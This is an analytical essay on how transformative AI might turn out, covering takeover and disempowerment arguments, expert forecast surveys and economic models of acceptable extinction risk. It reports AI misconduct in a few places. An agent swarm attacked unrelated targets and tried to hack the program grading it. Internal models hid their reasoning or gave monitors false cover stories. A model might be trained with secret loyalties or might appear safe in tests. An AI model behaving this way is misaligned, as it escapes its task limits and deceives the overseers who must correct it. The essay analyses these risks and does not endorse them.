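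The fifth step makes the argument so bleak. Engineers normally learn from failures, but a method for controlling superhuman AI must work on the first system that could defeat us if the method failed. Engineers could test it beforehand only on systems too weak to defeat us. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test at length on the ground but can't retrieve for repairs after launch.

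### How well does training control goals?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei replies to the second and third steps by drawing on experience with real models. The argument depends on the assumption that an AI pursues one coherent goal with single-minded efficiency. According to his company's research, models are much messier. They first learn from a huge amount of human writing, which gives them a range of humanlike characters, and later training mostly selects among these characters. He thinks people who don't work with AI every day underestimate how often neat theories about its behaviour turn out to be wrong.

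This is a good reason to doubt that disaster is certain, but Amodei doesn't take it as a reason to feel safe. Humanlike characters can be paranoid or violent. A model might also learn rebellion from science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game where the aim is to eliminate the other players. If some strange behaviours are persistent and destructive, and models keep getting more capable, those behaviours could cause a catastrophe. Amodei considers this weaker claim plausible.

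El Louadi is more dismissive. He points out that today's models tend to flatter their users and agree with them, which looks more like excessive deference than a pursuit of power. But the flattery is also a small example of training that produced something developers didn't want. It arose because people gave higher ratings to answers they liked.

Amodei describes a much more serious example from the summer of 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Some of the agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and they also tried to hack into the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly aligned but more capable could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He says similar but less severe incidents have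 happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The incident supports the first two steps of the argument and gives a little support to the third, since breaking into other computers is one way to acquire resources. It doesn't show that the agents had a goal of their own that they would have kept in other situations. People discovered the incident and could investigate it, so mistakes at this level of capability can still be corrected.

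Much therefore depends on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Amodei thinks they do. He says a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone competently, and compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 can deceive and cheat, so he expects an extra year or two of studying them to reduce the risk greatly. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a model that can't yet overpower humans has a strong incentive to appear safe. If so, tests would not reveal the most important difference between the last harmless model and the first dangerous one.

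In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the odds depend on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold them back when something seems wrong. He still opposes a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he now wants a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

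### Losing control by giving it away

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a different route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which no AI has to rebel and there may be no particular day when humanity loses control.

They begin by asking why institutions serve people at all. Elections and laws are part of the reason, but institutions also need people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and a song or an idea spreads only if people pass it on. If AI can do all of this more cheaply, the need disappears. Countries that depend on oil revenue hint at what might follow, because their rulers don't have to bargain with citizens for taxes.

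Every step could look sensible, because a company that keeps people in charge of decisions loses customers to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps them in charge may fall behind its rivals. Changes in one area also make the others worse, since wealth that no longer comes from workers can buy political influence that protects it. If the economy grew tenfold while wages fell from 60% to 3% of income, total wages would fall by half.

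Some of this pressure is already visible inside AI companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that AI now writes most of the company's code and many of the documents in which people there reason about strategy. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) says that one of the biggest tasks is working out how to "get out of the way", because people often slow the AI systems down. He means this as a practical observation about productivity, but it also describes the incentive that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

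The best reply is that people don't lose their rights when they stop being useful. Pensioners do no paid work, yet they vote, own property and have considerable political influence. If AI systems do what their users ask, people could also ask them to warn of a loss of control and help prevent it. Oil wealth doesn't always lead to tyranny either. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, plausibly because its institutions were already strong.

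Norway's example gives reason for both hope and caution. Its government still taxes its citizens, and pensioners can rely on states that still need younger workers. No country has tried to maintain a democracy when it needed nobody's labour. If Norway is the right model, people would have to set up institutions that share out wealth and power before AI makes most of them economically unnecessary, and a fast intelligence explosion would leave little time for that.

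### An army that never refuses orders

A small group could also seize power deliberately, with AI that does exactly what it is told. Even the worst dictators have needed the cooperation of many others, and soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot. Amodei thinks that AI could remove this limit. He describes four tools that would help someone to take power or keep it:

- swarms of armed drones that need hardly any human operators;
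- surveillance that reads everyone's messages and picks out the disloyal;
- propaganda fitted to each person over months or years;
- strategic advice better than any human adviser could give.

He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democratic governments that might turn these tools on their own citizens, then about undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then about AI companies themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) adds secret loyalties to these concerns. A developer might train a model to serve one person without tests detecting it, and the armed forces might later adopt that model or its successors.

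The natural reply is that rivals would have AI as well. Drones can fight drones, and no single company or country controls all the computing power. But a self-reinforcing loop could turn a small lead into a big one. Take the growth equation with exponent p = 2, and suppose that two developers follow the same curve three months apart, with the leader heading for infinity after 24 months and the follower after 27. The ratio of their technology levels after t months is

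(27 − t)/(24 − t).

The leader starts only 12.5% ahead of the follower, but is twice as advanced after 21 months and four times as advanced after 23 months. With ordinary exponential growth and a three-month lead, the ratio would stay constant.

Real leads are probably less secure than this. A limit on how quickly each generation of AI can be developed, or on how well it can perform, would slow the leader first, and followers can copy published ideas or steal unpublished ones. Amodei points out that a balance between countries wouldn't protect the people inside them, because several regimes could each use AI to make their rule permanent.

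He wants democracies to deny China advanced chips and gain the upper hand in AI, but this would reduce the danger from one government by strengthening others. He also wants companies to coordinate on slowing down, with outside evaluators and government involvement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under a plan from the head of the company that is winning. The concentration of power also worries people who doubt the other routes to disaster. El Louadi considers a machine takeover pure speculation but classes the concentration of power as a harm that is already happening, and says that four firms control 90% of computing power.

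### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect neither utopia nor extinction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing methods, building useful products with them, and the much slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories, for example, gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The big gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned whole buildings and retrained their workers.

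Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, especially in medicine and other fields where errors are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that people control the world more through tools and institutions than through intelligence, and that those tools now include AI. They therefore think people can stay in charge using ordinary methods, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They also expect society to have time to fix problems as they appear.

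This view is compatible with transformative AI, as long as the transformation takes decades. The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute it, since Narayanan and Kapoor never said that methods would stop improving.

The way AI companies now work is a bigger challenge to the idea that AI spreads slowly. Clark went on leave in November 2025, and by the time he returned in late February, some of his colleagues had stopped writing code and were supervising AI that wrote it. Adoption there took a few months rather than decades, and an explosion in AI software would require rapid adoption by only a handful of companies like this one. Clark also complains that much of the rest of the world is in denial about what AI can already do. He takes this as an argument against calling AI normal, but we would also expect such denial if AI spreads slowly.

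Slow adoption also limits AI's benefits more than its dangers. A new drug helps people only once regulators approve it, doctors prescribe it and patients take it, whereas a cyberattack can harm people who haven't adopted anything, as the incident with OpenAI's agents showed. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders will use AI too, and that finding weaknesses in software helps the people who repair it as well as those who attack it. Even Amodei thinks defence may keep up in computer security, but he is more pessimistic about biology, because a virus spreads by itself while a vaccination campaign has to reach huge numbers of people.

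On this evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that most of the economy will change more slowly than AI does, so a rapid cure for poverty is less likely. This slower pace is much less reassuring about dangers that begin inside a few laboratories, where the technology has spread quickly.

### The Cuban missile crisis in 31 hours

If research sped up tenfold, governments and voters would face a century's worth of decisions in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by imagining everything from 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925.

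| Event | In history | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| First footprints on the Moon | 1969 | Mid-1929 |
| Second World War | Six years | About 7 months |
| Cuban missile crisis | 13 days | 31 hours |
| Nuclear close calls | One every several years | More than one a year |

Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, later wrote that if he and the others had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

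A singularity would cause trouble because technology would speed up while people mostly didn't. If everything sped up tenfold, including human thought, history would simply run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the same century at its normal pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions can be slow too. In 2020 the American drug regulator held its key meeting on a Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns that in the several years Congress can take to pass a law, AI could go from an amusing toy to something smarter than any expert.

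MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that fast progress would be worse than slow progress. AI could also give good advice, help rivals reach agreements and check that they keep them. But they reject the view that everything depends on alignment, after which obedient superintelligence can solve the remaining problems. Some of those problems would arrive before superintelligence. Others, such as agreeing to share power, are much easier to solve while nobody knows who will end up with that power.

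### Why survival might be far from enough

In a later essay, *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that humanity could avoid every catastrophe described above and still achieve only a small part of what was possible. They suspect that an ordinary good future would contain very little of the value of the best achievable one.

Their argument is that a future can go wrong in many separate ways, and that one serious error may be enough to lose most of its value. A rich and peaceful society might mistreat digital minds, or cause suffering to animals on an enormous scale. It might use nearly all the resources of space for something worthless, or simply have a mistaken idea of what makes life good. If these things combine like the factors in a product, then getting eight of them 80% right would give

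0.8⁸ = 17%

of the best possible value. Past societies are a reason to take this seriously. Many prosperous ones kept slaves, and most of their free citizens saw nothing wrong with it.

Priorities can depend heavily on how good the future would be if humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and its future would then be 10% as good as it could be. The expected value is 8% of the maximum. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise this to 10%, while making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would raise it to 80%.

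How fortunate or catastrophic a singularity would be depends heavily on how value increases with resources. If a galaxy full of happy people is a billion times as good as one happy planet, then wasting the galaxy is a terrible loss. But if most of what matters is that everyone has a long, free and interesting life, a civilisation that survived in peace and plenty could get close to the best future without leaving the solar system. The factors that determine how good the future is may also share a cause, because a society wise enough to get one of them right would probably get others right too.

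People with different values might also be able to trade. Someone who wants to fill distant galaxies with life and someone who wants to grow old in a quiet village hardly compete for the same resources. But such trades can only work if power remains spread among people with different values, which is another reason to worry about concentrated power.

Whether a merely comfortable future would count as good luck depends on what we compare it with. S in Rescher's formula would be large and positive if we compared that future with life today, but it could be a huge missed opportunity compared with the best achievable future.

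### Fortunate for whom?

People alive today would gain most from fast medical progress, if it came in time. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The benefits would not reach everyone at once. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the very poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and that even this would take a huge effort. Someone could also lose their job to AI years before a treatment it helped develop saves their life.

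Future people have different interests from ours. A ten-year delay would do them little harm if it made their world safer, whereas a permanent dictatorship might harm every generation after ours. Extinction is harder to classify because, if luck must be luck *for* someone, people who never exist can't be unlucky, however much value is lost. Philosophers disagree about whether this loss counts, and the answer determines whether extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

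The AI systems themselves may matter morally too. MacAskill and Moorhouse list digital beings worthy of moral consideration among the challenges an intelligence explosion would bring. Nobody knows whether AI systems could be conscious, but if they could, conscious systems might soon far outnumber humans.

| Outcome | For most people now alive | For future people | For AI systems, if they are conscious |
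|---|---|---|---|
| Widely shared progress under human control | Very good | Very good if it lasts | Depends on how people treat them |
| Misaligned takeover | Fatal | They never exist | Could be good or terrible |
| Gradual disempowerment | Possibly comfortable at first | Probably bad | Could be good or terrible |
| Permanent dictatorship | Bad, except for the rulers | Bad | Probably servitude |

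The last column could reverse the overall verdict. A world where everyone is healthy and rich might depend on the forced labour of billions of suffering machines, and we would struggle to notice their suffering because developers would have trained them to be pleasant to work with. A world without humans might contain an enormous number of happy artificial minds, or only machines that feel nothing.

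## How likely do researchers and forecasters think each outcome is?

The typical expert expects AI to do more good than harm, and puts the chance that it will kill a tenth of humanity this century at about 5%. Individual estimates range from almost zero to more than 50%. Most people who give these estimates have underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is a reason to treat the low estimates with some caution.

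### What the newest panel expects

The most recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The panel consists of AI experts, "superforecasters" with an excellent record on short-range questions, and members of the public.

In April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Level 8 is the technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is the technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Levels 9 and 10 together roughly match this report's definition of "transformative AI", so experts gave it about a 35% chance by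 2040. Superforecasters gave it almost as much.

Most experts (57.5%) and superforecasters (69.8%) expect AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

The table combines two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and its sequel, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. They asked about specific dangers and benefits in two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. An "AI catastrophe" means that more than 10% of people die within five years.

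| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

Experts expect faster AI progress to increase both the danger and the benefits. When the question didn't specify a scenario, they put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

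The benefits experts expect are much smaller than the 150-year lifespans and 20% growth in poor countries that Amodei hopes for. Even with rapid progress, the median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050 and poorer ones by about 6%, and gives only a one-in-ten chance that rich economies will grow by 10% or more. Many panellists wrote that people die of these diseases because of poverty and weak health systems, which better drugs wouldn't fix. They also expect life satisfaction, now 5.44 out of 10 worldwide, to reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040. The median expert apparently imagines machines as able as the best humans, but nothing like a singularity.

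The catastrophe figures also leave out disasters that kill few people, such as a permanent dictatorship or gradual disempowerment. The panel's closest question to these was about democracy. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

### Researchers who took both extremes seriously

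In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, ran a much larger survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. They got 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

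The mean is higher than the median because a minority were very worried. Five researchers who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55% would produce the same median and mean. Only one of those five thinks the risk is 5%, so "researchers think the risk is 5%" would describe the group poorly.

Respondents also judged how good or bad the long-run effects of machines better than humans at every task would be. About 68% thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Many people on both sides therefore thought that both very good and very bad outcomes were possible, but disagreed about how likely each was.

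AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its methodology *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon".

### Experts against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters and specialists in particular dangers from June to October 2022. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives their median forecasts for all causes combined, and the tournament also produced separate forecasts for AI.

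| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |

The groups differed most over AI, where the experts' figure was almost six times the other group's. Individual estimates varied far more. Among nonzero answers, the middle 90% of estimates of the chance of extinction from AI ranged from one in a million or less to 37%.

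*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later study in which 22 people who disagreed strongly worked together to understand why. The concerned group, all of them domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer were yes, and the concerned group would be reassured if it were no. But this question was expected to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between the groups.

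They agreed much more about the distant future. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. The sceptics thought drastic change takes a long time.

The study's definition of existential catastrophe may also have mattered. It meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy. An AI takeover that left many humans alive in a thriving machine economy wouldn't count. One critic said the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI.

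### Who has been right about AI so far?

Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 yet, but we can check what the same kinds of people predicted about AI's abilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

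Other results fit this pattern:

- In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did.
- The median superforecaster also gave only a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.
- In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which launched LEAP, experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them, and Alpöge released his proof a year later.
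- In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert expected AI to manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Before the survey had even closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The sceptics' errors about speed are some reason to think they are also wrong about the danger. The median LEAP expert puts the risk of a catastrophe this century at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Someone who gave each scenario equal odds would put the risk at 6%, and would raise it to 10% on becoming certain that progress will be rapid. Correcting the median expert's view of speed therefore can't raise their estimate above 10%, which is half the concerned group's figure for a different and generally worse event.

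The rest depends on whether people can control AI and how they will respond to accidents. LEAP's members disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws in time, and so did Carlsmith and Soares. A good record of forecasting AI capabilities is less useful here. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, notes that a well-known 2021 forecast for 2026 got most of the technology right but most of the politics wrong.

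*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, September 2026) reports that four leading AI models gave a median forecast of 6% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, more than twice the human experts' figures. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The best systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that we don't yet know how far this skill carries over to unusual ones. The models were also trained on what people have written about AI risk, so their forecasts aren't independent evidence.

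### Fear inside the laboratories

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics doubted explosive growth more than company researchers did. The company researchers may know more, because they have seen models that outside forecasters haven't, but people who expect AI to change everything are also more likely to join an AI company.

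In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. They also wrote that AI could help create a dramatically better future.

The warnings became blunter in September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many senior people choose milder words for the press (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously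 high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

In November, Mills reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the humans monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

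This is important evidence about the state of the technology, and these employees have a financial reason to want releases to go ahead. But it isn't a survey, so "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a journalist. And a model can be too dangerous to release without being likely to cause human extinction, for example because it would help criminals break into computers.

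*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

### How the question changes the answer

Small changes in wording can shift forecasts as much as new evidence can. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked a different set of respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans failing to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question, which looks like the conjunction fallacy again.

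Asking researchers an open-ended question gives a different impression. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation describes asking over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and concludes that they were mostly not concerned about an existential threat. Both results could be right, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as their main worry.

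People can also misreport an answer. In 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute later described this as a 25% chance of human extinction, a narrower claim.

LEAP's organisers reported that experts gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, points out that the question asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected the panel to be divided, could have answered 23% while thinking rapid progress impossible. The institute corrected the wording of its report but said that its main findings still stood.

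Verbal scales are harder still to interpret, because "moderate" may mean 2% to one person and 30% to another. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. But members of the public in LEAP gave only a 35% chance that AI would cause even one event by 2050 that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, while experts gave 62%.

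The choice of respondents can matter even more. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees answered a version of the 2023 extinction question. Their median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. Much of this difference probably arose because people who worry about AI are more likely to attend such events. The 85% of researchers who didn't respond to the AI Impacts survey may also have had different views from those who did, though it isn't obvious in which direction.

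No choice of wording or sample would give these forecasts a track record, because extinction can happen only once. If humanity survives to 2100, that outcome will have had a probability of 99.88% according to the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration and 80% according to the concerned group. Survival would therefore favour the sceptics by a factor of only

0.9988 / 0.80 ≈ 1.25,

which is very weak evidence after three-quarters of a century. If the concerned group turned out to be right, there might be nobody left to tell them.

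### Two optimists with the same average

Even a perfectly honest and well-informed forecast loses a lot when we reduce it to one number. Suppose that 0 stands for a world about as good as today's, −100 for extinction, +20 for a moderately better world and +100 for a wonderful one. Ada and Ben give these odds:

| | Extinction (−100) | Moderately better (+20) | Wonderful (+100) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
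| Ada | 2% | 95% | 3% | +20 |
| Ben | 20% | 50% | 30% | +20 |

Asked whether AI will be good on balance, Ada and Ben both say yes, to the same degree. Ben looks like a pessimist when asked only about extinction and like the greater optimist when asked only about a wonderful future, because he expects something like a singularity and is unsure how it will go. Ada expects something close to normal technology. Better evidence that an intelligence explosion was coming should move her odds towards Ben's, but it might not change her average at all.

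## How should a chance of great benefit be weighed against a chance of ruin?

Ada and Ben tied because we scored a wonderful world at +100 and extinction at −100. With different scores, Ben's 20% chance of extinction could look like a good bet or a terrible one. The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have each calculated how big a risk of extinction the benefits of advanced AI could justify. Depending on the assumptions, their answers range from less than 2% to 97%.

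### The break-even rule

Suppose we can keep the world as it is, with value V₀, or take a gamble. With probability 1 − q the gamble leads to a better world, with value V₁, and with probability q it leads to extinction. If extinction has a value of zero and only the average matters, the gamble is worth taking when

(1 − q) × V₁ ≥ V₀, or q ≤ 1 − V₀/V₁.

The highest acceptable risk is 50% if success would double the value of the world, and 9% if success would make the world 10% better.

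To estimate how much better AI could make life, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from the figure of about $250,000 for the value of a year of life to an average American. That is roughly six times what the person consumes in a year. So let a year of life at today's standard be worth 6 units, and let c be consumption relative to today. Two common ways to value a richer life are then

6 + log c and 7 − 1/c.

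A year of life today is worth 6 units on both curves, and a small pay rise adds as much on one as on the other. But every doubling of consumption adds the same amount on the first (logarithmic) curve, while on the second each doubling adds half as much as the last, so a year of life can never be worth more than 7 units, however wealthy people become.

| Consumption rises | Highest acceptable risk, 6 + log c | Highest acceptable risk, 7 − 1/c |
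|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10% | 8% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
| 1,000 times | 54% | 14% |
| Without limit | Anything short of certain death | 14% |

Jones finds the bottom of the middle column unappealing, and economists mostly prefer curves that flatten out. But the second curve falls below zero when c is less than 1/7, which implies that living on under about $5,700 a year is worse than being dead. Many people in poor countries live on less and would disagree. The curve may describe a comfortable American fairly well, but we shouldn't apply it to everyone.

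### When to switch the machine off

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year for as long as people run it, but each year also brings a 1% chance of extinction. Another year is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than

10% / 1% = 10 years of consumption.

It starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need the extra money less. On the logarithmic curve it reaches 10 only after consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of one in three. On the 7 − 1/c curve it reaches 10 after consumption has risen by just 57%, so people should switch the AI off after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

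If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, the limit is 5 and people shouldn't switch the AI on at all, whichever curve they use. Jones made up both figures to show how sensitive the answer is to the danger.

The answer also depends on how much a person already consumes. On the second curve, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years. The first person would want to run the AI even at a 2% annual risk, while the second would refuse even at 1%.

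### Why longer lives matter more than riches

Jones's second model has a one-off risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, they get richer faster and may also live for 200 years. The table shows the highest acceptable risk and adds a third curve that flattens out even more sharply.

| If AI succeeds, it brings | Nearly logarithmic | 7 − 1/c | Flatter still |
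|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and 200-year lives | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and 200-year lives | 95% | 30% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1% on the middle curve, about half the 14% in the simple example, because people would have grown much richer without AI anyway.

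Wealth can raise the value of a year from 6 units to 7 at most, but a second century of life adds a hundred years worth at least 6 units each. If later years count as much as earlier ones, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the value of their lives and justifies a risk of 50%. Jones discounts later years, which lowers the acceptable risk. If we put 200-year lives into his formula but leave growth at 2%, the highest acceptable risk is 26%, more than three times what infinite wealth alone would justify.

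The highest acceptable risk of extinction therefore depends heavily on medical progress, and most experts expect much less of it than there is in Jones's scenario. In the LEAP panel's median forecasts for rapid progress, Americans live about 12% longer than under slow progress, and rich economies grow by 5%. Those figures lower the highest acceptable risk to about 8%. That is slightly below the 10% chance the panel gives to an AI catastrophe by 2100, though the 10% also covers disasters short of extinction.

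Jones also tried giving the distant future much more weight. If lives don't get longer, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, since more is at stake. If they do, it rises to 91%, but that figure assumes a constant birth rate, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example, where the same number of people are born each year, doubling their lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50%.

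### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the possible benefit of much longer lives. He objects to comparing developing superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play that game stay healthy. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

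He deliberately takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they would live for about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately therefore raises their life expectancy if

(1 − q) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

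The choice isn't only between now and never, because safety work can lower the risk while people wait. Waiting has a cost, since about 2.5% of the people now alive die each year. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (2.5%), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (0.07%) and s is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If s is zero, this gives 97% again.

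| Safety work cuts the risk each year by | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting longest makes sense when safety work moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little when the work is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast.

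Bostrom then adds complications. In the case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years if people discount later years of life by 3% a year. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, they should launch at once. If they also moderately dislike gambling with their lifespan, they should wait 1.1 years.

He also expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can study it directly. He advises reaching that point quickly and then pausing before using the system widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is between 3.6 months and 1.3 years in seven of his eight scenarios.

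People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait than others, so they should generally want an earlier launch of transformative AI. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, that is a reason to hurry.

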